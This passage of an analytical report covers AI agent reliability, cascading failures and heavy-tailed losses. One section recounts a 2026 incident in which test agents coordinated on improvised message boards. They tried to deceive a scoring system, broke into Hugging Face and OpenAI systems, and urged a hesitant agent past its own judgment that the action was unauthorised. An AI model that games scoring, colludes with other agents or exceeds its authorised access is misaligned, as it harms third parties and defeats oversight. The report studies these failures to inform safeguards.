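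Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next minute of human work, given that it has not failed yet, is always the same. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life. If T is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = (½)^(t/T)

The model predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5).

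METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the half-life model's prediction given the noise. But for Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original set of tasks gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The half-life model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The data were thin, though, and METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

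Part of the gap came from METR's own analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a mistake, which METR fixed in March 2026, had made all the curves too shallow. This lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. However, the ratio was still low for Claude Opus 4.6 after the correction:

| Method for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
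|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
| Adjusted, with the same slope for all AI models | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.19 |

The adjustments are uncertain because METR has to estimate the error in its task lengths. About 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length. Where nobody has completed a task, METR relies on an estimate of its length.

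Failures on very easy tasks also distort the curve. The standard formula predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so even a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 almost doubled to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline measure of ability, fell from 12 hours to 9. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose to more than 0.2.

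METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, but warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so results from newer models do not settle the matter.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

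Here s sets the time scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard falls over time, as the risk of death does for newborn babies. If k is above 1, it rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every AI model, with the most advanced ones between 0.6 and 0.9. For humans, k was about 0.37.

This persuaded Ord to abandon the idea of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The hazard might fall because agents that survive the first part of a task have understood it, or because agents recover from their mistakes.

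But mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in his original paper. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour, the other half have a half-life of 10 hours, and the hazard is constant within each task. In the first hour of work, 28 percent of attempts fail. Between the tenth and eleventh hours, only 7 percent of the remaining attempts fail, because nearly all the attempts at hard tasks have already ended. Someone who looked only at the combined curve would think the agents were becoming more reliable.

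Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs give more information about how the hazard changes. If it is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, because both require the agent to get through two hours of equally risky work. The single two-hour success should be more likely if the hazard falls during a task, since the second hour is then safer than the first, and less likely if the hazard rises.

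In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any agent. In the original set of tasks, the results for each of the five most capable models suggested a rising hazard. The larger set gave mixed results, and when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise.

The test also relies on assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data. One is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, but longer tasks may be harder from the start. Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task, and inserting errors to see whether the agents recover.

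### From 50 percent to very high reliability

These disagreements matter most for tasks where failure is serious. The next table shows the longest task that a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours could complete at different levels of reliability. It compares a constant hazard with a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the typical value that Ord took from Hamilton's results.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
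|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

At 80 percent the curves differ by a factor of two, and at 99.9 percent by a factor of almost 80. Even curves that fit the data about equally well can differ this much. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's standard curve does, and concludes that such horizons are deeply uncertain. METR has 228 tasks, and Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 to tell the curves apart at failure rates around 1 in 10,000.

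Even estimates of the 80% horizon differ. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. For what a METR researcher took to be Opus 4.5, this gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 5 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR agreed that randomly picked tasks were the right standard, but suggested that Moss's result was too low because Moss treated guessed task lengths like measured ones.

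The time a task takes humans is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI on some of the shorter tasks that matter for high reliability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how hard METR's tasks are for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Giving an agent a 3-minute task instead of a 30-minute one may therefore do little to make it more reliable.

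METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same rate as those at lower reliability, but even if they do, that would not show how long they are today. The grid's assumed failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 per action is far too low to estimate from any of these curves, so the grid's operators would have to measure that rate directly.

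### Systematic and random errors

The repeated runs also show that failures are not spread evenly. Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs of one AI model on one task had the same result 83 percent of the time. This would have been about 60 percent if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task. Many failures therefore seem to come from something about the particular task that makes the agent fail repeatedly.

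*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates errors that repeat from errors that vary, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct output of a generator on the invented grid is 100 megawatts. One agent always sets it to 110. Its bias is 10 and its variance is zero, so its mean squared error is 100. Another agent sets it to 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Its average is correct, so it has no bias, but its variance is 100, which gives the same error. *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the proportion of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

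The researchers tested advanced models on tasks including science questions and programming. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even after the researchers controlled for task difficulty. Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In an artificial environment, variance came to account for most of the error as the models grew. The researchers conclude that failures of this kind would look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing the wrong goal.

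However, variance can make up a larger share of the total error even when random errors do not increase. Suppose a new model reduces the total error from 100 to 10 and squared bias from 50 to 1. Variance then falls from 50 to 9, although its share of the error rises from 50 to 90 percent.

The result also depends on what counts as an error. METR records only success or failure, and GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it succeeded half the time on average in the third with mixed results, variance would make up at most a sixth of its error, and most of its failures would count as systematic. But GPT-5 might have failed the same task in a different way each time, which a more detailed measure would count as variance. Conversely, an agent that pursued a harmful goal by a different route in each run could look incoherent if researchers compared only its actions.

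The formula is also less informative about rare catastrophes because it describes average error. An AI whose ordinary mistakes are almost all random could still have a systematic fault that appears only in unusual conditions. That fault would add very little to the average, even if it could do great damage.

Despite these problems, the distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Averaging ten independent answers from the second generator agent would reduce its variance from 100 to 10, but averaging ten from the first would still give 110. The first agent's operators would have to find out why it is wrong and change its instructions or training, or check its decisions with a system that does not share the fault. Averaging also requires several answers before anyone acts, so it cannot help once an agent has switched off the wrong generator.

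## How one failure spreads through a system

When an AI agent on a hypothetical power grid switches off the wrong generator, the harm stays small if other generators can make up the lost power. The harm is much greater if the extra load causes a second generator to shut down, which then overloads a third. Engineers call this a cascade, a sequence of failures in which each one makes further failures more likely.

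### The branching ratio

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process, which epidemiologists also use for outbreaks of disease. Each failure directly causes a random number of further failures, and each of those can cause more. The branching ratio, R, is the average number that one failure directly causes. A single first failure leads on average to R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade is

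1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

With R at 0.9, the average cascade has 10 failures. At 0.99 it has 100.

But few cascades are close to the average size. The next table assumes that the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution.

| R | Average size | Stop at the first failure | Reach 100 failures | Reach 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | almost never | almost never |
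| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | 4.1% | 0.15% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7.1% | 1.7% |

Everyday incidents look much the same in the last three rows, because about four in ten stop at the first failure. An operator who counted only the incidents that stop there would need hundreds of incidents to tell an R of 0.9 from an R of 0.99. Yet cascades of 1,000 failures are about 1,700 times more common at 0.99 than at 0.9.

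When R is exactly 1, cascade sizes follow a power law in which a cascade 100 times larger is only about ten times rarer. When R is above 1, a cascade may not stop until it runs out of parts, though many die out early by chance. At an R of 1.1, about 82 percent of cascades that start from one failure stop by themselves, and the rest keep growing. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) calculates cascade sizes in systems of 100,000 and 200,000 parts for values of R between 0.9 and 1.1. In its model, most cascades are either very small or very large when R is above 1.

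When R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is close to its critical value of 1, a small change in R matters more than the size of the first fault. Raising R from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the average cascade from 10 failures to 100. If R stayed at 0.9, ten parts would have to fail at the start, instead of one, to produce the same increase. When R is low, the size of the first fault matters more. At an R of 0.2, the average cascade has 1.25 failures, so stopping all spread would prevent only a fifth of the failures.

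On the invented grid, a spreading deviation has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a catastrophe. That chance corresponds to an R of about 0.87 if a catastrophe means at least 100 failed parts. If heavier use of the power lines raised R to 0.95, the chance would be about 4 in 100, and catastrophes would happen about once in 660 years instead of once in 2,740.

Nobody can look up R for a real system. *Distribution of blackouts* discusses a conjecture by Carreras and colleagues that power grids tend towards an R of 1 on their own. This would explain why blackout sizes seem to follow a power law, but it is unclear how grids would get there. One suggestion is that companies load the lines more heavily until a blackout makes them invest. If engineers think that R is between 0.91 and 0.99, the average cascade could have anywhere from 11 to 100 failures. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages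 spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) uses outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, an American utility. It still recommends using an approximate model rather than leaving cascades out, which seems right because leaving them out amounts to assuming that R is zero.

### Shifted load

In the basic branching model, every failure has the same R, whatever has already failed. This is often wrong for a power grid, because electricity that one line can no longer carry moves to the others. Suppose ten identical lines together bring 800 megawatts into a city, and each can carry 100. After one fails, the other nine carry 89 megawatts each. After another fails, the remaining eight each carry 100, their limit. One more failure raises the load to 114 megawatts per line, and the last seven lines all fail.

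The first two failures cause no others, but the third causes seven. An operator who saw only the first two might conclude that R was zero. If demand rises to 920 megawatts, a single failure brings down all ten lines. The spare capacity that keeps R low looks like waste on ordinary days, so there is constant pressure to use it.

### Shared flaws

Many parts can also fail together without any failure spreading from one to another. AI agents that run on the same model are especially prone to this kind of failure, described earlier as common-cause failure. If a flaw in the model makes one agent mishandle a certain kind of request, it may make a thousand others mishandle it too, and disconnecting them from each other would not prevent this.

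Shared flaws also weaken safeguards. Suppose the invented grid has two, an automatic monitor and a limiter that blocks extreme commands, and each misses 1 deviation in 100. If the misses are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000, which is the assumed chance of spreading. But perhaps the operators built both on the same AI model. Nuclear engineers describe this with a number called the beta factor, β, which is the proportion of each safeguard's failures that come from a shared cause. If each safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

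βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance of spreading, per deviation | Average interval between catastrophes | Expected yearly loss from catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,740 years | $365 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1,380 years | $720 million |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 253 years | $3.9 billion |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 27 years | $36.5 billion |

If the two safeguards share a tenth of their failures, the annual probability of a catastrophe rises nearly elevenfold, from 1 in 2,740 to about 1 in 253. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem, because neither has become less reliable. Adding a third with the same flaw would reduce the chance of a failure spreading by only about 7 percent, compared with 99 percent if the failures were independent.

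### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its power lines. In its final report, *August 14th Blackout*, the Task Force calls this the common cause of four line failures that afternoon. Three were major lines, and two of those had not had a sustained outage in the previous two and a half years. Multiplying the three lines' separate failure rates would have made it seem almost impossible for them to fail within an hour of each other.

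FirstEnergy's alarm system had also broken down, so its operators did not understand what was happening. Each failed line shifted its load onto others. At 4:05 p.m. another major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected, and the cascade could no longer be controlled. In the next four and a half minutes, 29 generating units shut down. Another 50 followed in under seven seconds, and then more than 400 within about two minutes. By 4:13 p.m., 265 power plants had lost at least one unit.

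Protective devices called relays sped up the spread. They disconnect a line when they detect a fault such as a short circuit, but many also disconnected lines that were only heavily loaded. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimates that some of these lines could otherwise have carried the extra load for 20 to 30 minutes, perhaps long enough for operators to act. It also found that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed might have prevented the blackout.

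The cascade stopped without manual intervention. The disturbance weakened with distance, and dense networks of high-voltage lines absorbed some of it. As lines disconnected, the grid broke into islands, some of which had enough generation to keep running after automatic equipment cut off part of the demand. Which line touched a tree first may have been a matter of chance, but the untrimmed trees and missing alarms were systematic faults.

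### The 2010 flash crash

American share prices had already been falling on 6 May 2010 when, at 2:32 p.m., an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staffs of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs the afternoon. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size, which also took price and time into account, had lasted more than five hours.

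High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. The price of the futures fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. The disruption spread to individual shares as other automated traders withdrew, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60 percent away from their values moments before, with some shares selling for a penny.

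At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the futures price began to recover. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The selling program had a systematic flaw, because it would have behaved the same way in any falling market. How much it contributed to the crash is disputed, and what started the crash is less certain than what amplified it. The Chicago exchange argued that the sale was too small a part of the market to have caused the crash, and American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that day.

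### The 2024 CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 Coordinated Universal Time on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a small file describing new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file used 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software looked for the 21st, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had existed for months, but earlier files had never used the 21st piece, and CrowdStrike's tests had not caught the mismatch.

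Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, including those at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But many others crashed each time they started, and technicians had to repair them by hand. It took ten days to bring about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations back online.

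This was almost purely a common-cause failure. One crashed computer did not make the next one crash, so R between computers was close to zero, and a firewall between them would not have helped. The fault reached so many computers because CrowdStrike routinely sent such files to all its customers at nearly the same time. The disruption then cascaded through businesses that depended on the computers. Delta's crews and aircraft, for example, ended up in the wrong cities.

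### The 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives these figures, based on the messages and on about 1,300 records of individual agents.

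According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent that could not find a file left a note asking for it in an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the tests, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity broke the service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes. The leaders handling the response did not yet understand what the notes meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

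OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents. Within about a day, agents had set up two separate message boards. On the one that became the main board, 53 agents posted within three hours of the first message. Many of them were working on impossible tasks and looked for ways to deceive the scoring system. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. After an agent found a way in on 11 July, the proportion of active agents joining the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours.

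The fault was systematic, although chance probably decided which agent wrote the first message. Agents had built similar message boards before, and did so again soon after OpenAI erased one. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

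The message board made the problem worse because agents could use each other's discoveries and instructions. One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another then posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and it did. The agents' failures also had a common cause, since about 95 percent of those in the attack ran on the same model. The agents were not identical, though, and some refused to join.

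No OpenAI safeguard is known to have stopped the attack. Early on 12 July a large number of agents, including the leading coordinators, suddenly stopped running, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alert that led to the discovery until 19 July, after agents had also broken into some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But it improved those monitors with the benefit of hindsight, so they might do less well against an unfamiliar problem.

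The shared cause may also have affected the investigation. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records because there were far too many for people to read, and about 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on that same model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had been deceptive.

### What four cases can show

These four cases show that a fault can spread much further than its size would suggest, and they show some of the ways this happens, but not how often. People investigate disasters at length but pay little attention to the thousands of failed power lines and strange agent messages that led nowhere. An estimate of R based on these four cases would therefore likely be too high.

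The Hugging Face attack stands out from a larger group of incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. This count does not give the rate of such incidents, because nobody knows how many agents ran without one or how many incidents companies missed.

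A systematic fault helped start all four cases. If such faults helped start only half of all large cascades, four picked at random would all have one about 6 percent of the time. This is mild evidence that systematic faults matter more than isolated chance errors. The evidence is weaker because the cases are not a random sample and because investigators are good at finding a fault once they know where to look.

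### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that people have no time to intervene.

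A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture can be held the following week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought that nuclear power stations were both complex and tightly coupled. His main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when several small faults combined and misleading instruments led operators to reduce the emergency cooling. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, not because they are common.

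Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. When a system is complex, the people nearest the problem need freedom to work out what is happening, but tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so everyone needs to follow a central plan. He concluded that societies should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where jets take off and land within minutes of each other on a crowded deck. Crews follow strict procedures in routine work, but in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even junior sailors can stop a landing. They train constantly, check each other's work and report their own mistakes. The findings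 suggest that good organisation can make accidents very rare, though the researchers did not claim it could rule them out.

A good safety record may reflect either skill or luck, so it does not settle the argument. Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group. But Sagan found many near misses in the archives and leaned towards Perrow's view, partly because officers had reasons to hide mistakes instead of learning from them.

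Where a fleet of agents falls in Perrow's theory depends on what the agents can affect and how quickly. Agents that write drafts for people to check next week are complex but loosely coupled. Agents that share tools and act within seconds on a power grid or a market are complex and tightly coupled. OpenAI's tests were clearly complex, since agents turned a service for supplying software into a means of communication. The tests were less tightly coupled than a power grid, because weeks passed between the first warnings and the break-in, so people had time to act.

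The Berkeley researchers would look first at the company running the fleet. By their standards, OpenAI fell short in late May and June, when staff saw warning signs but did not make sure someone with authority understood them and stopped the runs. OpenAI's reforms, which include clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting it, resemble the practices on aircraft carriers. But carrier crews rely on years of experience with aircraft that change slowly. AI companies replace their models every few months, so they may have little time to learn how one fleet fails before they have to run another.

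The argument that this attack resulted from organisational failure is therefore stronger than the argument that it was inevitable. That could change as agents become faster. If a future fleet could do in ten minutes what this one did in three days, good reporting between teams would help little unless somebody had already built an automatic way to stop the fleet.

### Barriers and their costs

A rough formula helps to compare ways of limiting the spread. If each failure reaches c other parts, and each of those fails as a result with probability q, then each failure directly causes an average of R = c × q more. With 30 contacts and a 3 percent chance for each, R is 0.9 and the average cascade has 10 failures. Halving either the number of contacts or the probability reduces R to 0.45 and the average cascade to fewer than 2 failures.

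Isolation reduces the number of contacts through which a failure can spread. Québec's grid connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which do not easily pass on disturbances, and nearly all of the province kept its power during the 2003 blackout. However, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force points out that these links cannot supply instant help when a generator fails unexpectedly. Isolating AI agents similarly prevents them from sharing useful corrections as well as harmful ideas. OpenAI is building more isolated test environments and has paused some training while it improves them. It acknowledges that this has been expensive and has delayed its research.

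Circuit breakers stop activity automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, and they have to be fast. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule could have helped in July, but it would be far too slow for a blackout that spread in seven minutes. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

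False alarms are the main drawback of such systems. The invented grid averages one real deviation a day, but a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 action in 100,000 would stop the agents unnecessarily ten times a day. Operators who got tired of this might raise the limit or switch the monitor off. A false alarm can also do direct damage, as in 2003, when relays disconnected lines that could have kept working.

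Building safeguards on different models helps protect against shared flaws. If the invented grid's operators did this for the monitor and the limiter, and the proportion of shared failures fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, catastrophes would happen about once in 1,380 years instead of once in 253. But the operators would need to maintain and understand two systems, and one might be less capable than the other. Different companies also train their models on similar data with similar methods, so using two suppliers does not guarantee independent errors. Operators can check for shared errors by counting how often both systems miss the same test case.

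Delay gives people time to notice a fault before it reaches everyone. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1 percent of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases. But during that hour, the other 99 percent would lack protection against new attacks, and an attacker might use that time. Delay does the most harm where quick corrections keep a system stable. Making grid agents wait ten minutes before every action would delay their repairs as well as their mistakes.

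Safeguards can also add connections and give a system new ways to fail. Perrow described a reactor near Detroit that partly melted in 1966 after a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant. In three of the four cases above, something intended as protection helped the failure happen or spread. The relays in 2003 were meant to protect power lines, and CrowdStrike's software to protect computers. OpenAI's package service was partly a safety measure too, because it let agents install software without contacting the internet directly. But the service itself could connect to the internet, and the agents reached the internet through it.

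Disaster investigations make safeguards seem to cause failures more often than they do, because nobody writes a report when a relay disconnects a damaged line and prevents a blackout. Removing the relays would make the grid more dangerous. But a new safeguard reduces risk only if it prevents more failures than it causes, so operators have to examine what it connects to as well as what it blocks.

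OpenAI recommends using several overlapping but independent controls and having AI agents continually try to break through them. These attacks could reveal shared flaws and unexpected connections. But companies would have to run capable attacking agents close to the systems they want to protect, and OpenAI was testing such agents when it lost control of them in July.

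## Why a few extreme events can dominate expected harm

When the branching ratio R is exactly 1, larger cascades are rarer, but their size increases faster than their rarity. Large cascades therefore account for more of the expected damage than small ones, even though most operators will never see a large one. Whether AI failures behave like this depends on the tail of their loss distribution, the part covering rare, extreme losses.

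### Thin and heavy tails

Human height has a thin tail. The tallest person in a crowd of a thousand barely affects the crowd's average height, because nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else. Wealth has a heavy tail, so one billionaire in the same crowd could own more than everyone else combined.

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, also known as a power law. If the smallest possible loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

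P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. A loss ten times larger is a thousand times rarer if α is 3, but only ten times rarer if α is 1. When α is above 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1), where m is the minimum loss, and the worst fraction p of events causes a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss. The table assumes that m is $1 million.

| α | Average loss | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of events |
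|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | 1 in 1 billion | 5% |
| 2 | $2 million | 1 in 1 million | 10% |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 1 in 32,000 | 22% |
| 1.1 | $11 million | 1 in 2,000 | 66% |
| 1 | infinite | 1 in 1,000 | undefined |

If an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, had the same $11 million average as the Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, its chance of a loss above $1 billion would be less than 1 in 10³⁹.

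The average becomes infinite at α = 1 because each tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to it. Losses between $1 million and $10 million add $2.3 million, losses between $10 million and $100 million add another $2.3 million, and so on without end. At α = 1.1, each tenfold range adds about a fifth less than the one before, so the average is finite, at $11 million.

Exponents below 1 occur in real data. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) lists fitted values of about 0.4 for the size of wars, 0.3 to 0.5 for the area of forest fires and 0.7 for the number of victims in large identity-theft cases. The average size of these events is still finite because each has an upper limit. A fire, for example, cannot burn more than the whole forest. But the average depends heavily on that limit. With an exponent of 0.7, a limit ten times higher roughly doubles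 the expected loss.

On the invented grid, a serious deviation costs $1 million, except for the one in a million that costs $1 trillion. A Pareto distribution with α = 1 gives the same chance of reaching $1 trillion but also allows losses in between. With losses capped at $1 trillion, the expected loss per deviation is $14.8 million instead of $2 million, and the yearly total rises from $730 million to $5.4 billion. Losses between $10 million and $100 billion make up 62 percent of that total, so operators who planned only for minor faults and total disaster would overlook most of the expected harm.

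### What a record of past losses can miss

With a thin exponential tail, the average of 100 recorded losses would usually be within 20 percent of the true average. With a Pareto tail and α = 1.1, half of all records of 100 losses would contain none above $92 million, although losses above that size make up 64 percent of the expected loss. The average in records without such a loss is about $4 million, while the true average is $11 million. Half of all records of 1,000 losses would still contain none above $745 million, and losses above that size make up 52 percent of the expected loss. Most records therefore understate the average, although the few that include an enormous loss overstate it.

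Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that tries to estimate events larger than any in the record. Analysts commonly divide the record into equal periods, such as years, and keep only the largest event from each. If the distribution of these maxima settles down as the periods get longer, it has to approach one of three families. All three fit one formula for the chance that the maximum stays below a given level:

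G(z) = exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ))

Here z is the level after subtracting a typical maximum and dividing by a measure of spread, and ξ describes the tail. If ξ is negative, the maxima follow the Weibull family, which has a fixed upper limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−z)), the Gumbel family, which applies to thin tails such as the exponential. If ξ is positive, the maxima follow the Fréchet family, which applies to power laws, and ξ equals 1/α.

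Hydrologists can estimate a 1,000-year flood by fitting a curve to 80 yearly peaks, and researchers have used the same statistical theory to forecast rare outputs of language models. The method assumes that future events will come from the same process as past ones. That assumption can fail for a river when a new dam is built, and it fails for AI every few months, when companies replace their models.

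Short records also leave ξ very uncertain. Suppose 50 losses give a best estimate of 1.1 for α, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.4. The average loss is $3.5 million if the true value is 1.4, but infinite if it is 0.8.

### Black swans and dragon kings

Nassim Taleb, a writer and former trader, popularised the term "black swan" for an event that has a great effect, surprises the people it affects and seems explainable afterwards. He advises people to limit their exposure to such events instead of trying to predict them.

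Sornette, of ETH Zurich, links power laws to the view that nobody can identify the largest events in advance. On this view, one process produces events of every size, so the largest differ from the others only in size. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of a great earthquake, which would be a small earthquake that did not stop growing.

Sornette argues that many extreme events are instead "dragon kings", which are larger than the power law for smaller events predicts because an additional mechanism amplifies them. His simplest example is Paris, which is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities suggest. He attributes this to centuries of centralised government.

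Sornette's main evidence comes from financial crashes. The Nasdaq share index falls 10 percent in one day about once in four years, or 1,000 trading days. If daily falls were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in 4 million years, yet many crashes that large have occurred within decades. He therefore measures each unbroken run of losses as one event. About 99 percent of the Nasdaq's runs fitted a single curve, but the few largest did not. Across many markets, two-thirds of such outliers were crashes that followed bubbles, in which rising prices had attracted more buyers.

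Researchers tested the mechanism more directly in rats, using a drug that causes seizures by strengthening the connections between neurons. Seizure energy followed a power law in 9 rats on a low dose, but 19 rats on the highest dose they could tolerate had more large seizures than the power law predicted. This suggests that the same system can produce either pattern, depending on how strongly its parts affect each other. The blackout model with R above 1, in which most cascades were either very small or very large, also fits this idea.

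Apparent dragon kings can also be illusions. Some seismologists found unusually many large earthquakes along particular faults. Others replied that the excess disappears in data from the whole region, so it might have come from how researchers divided the map.

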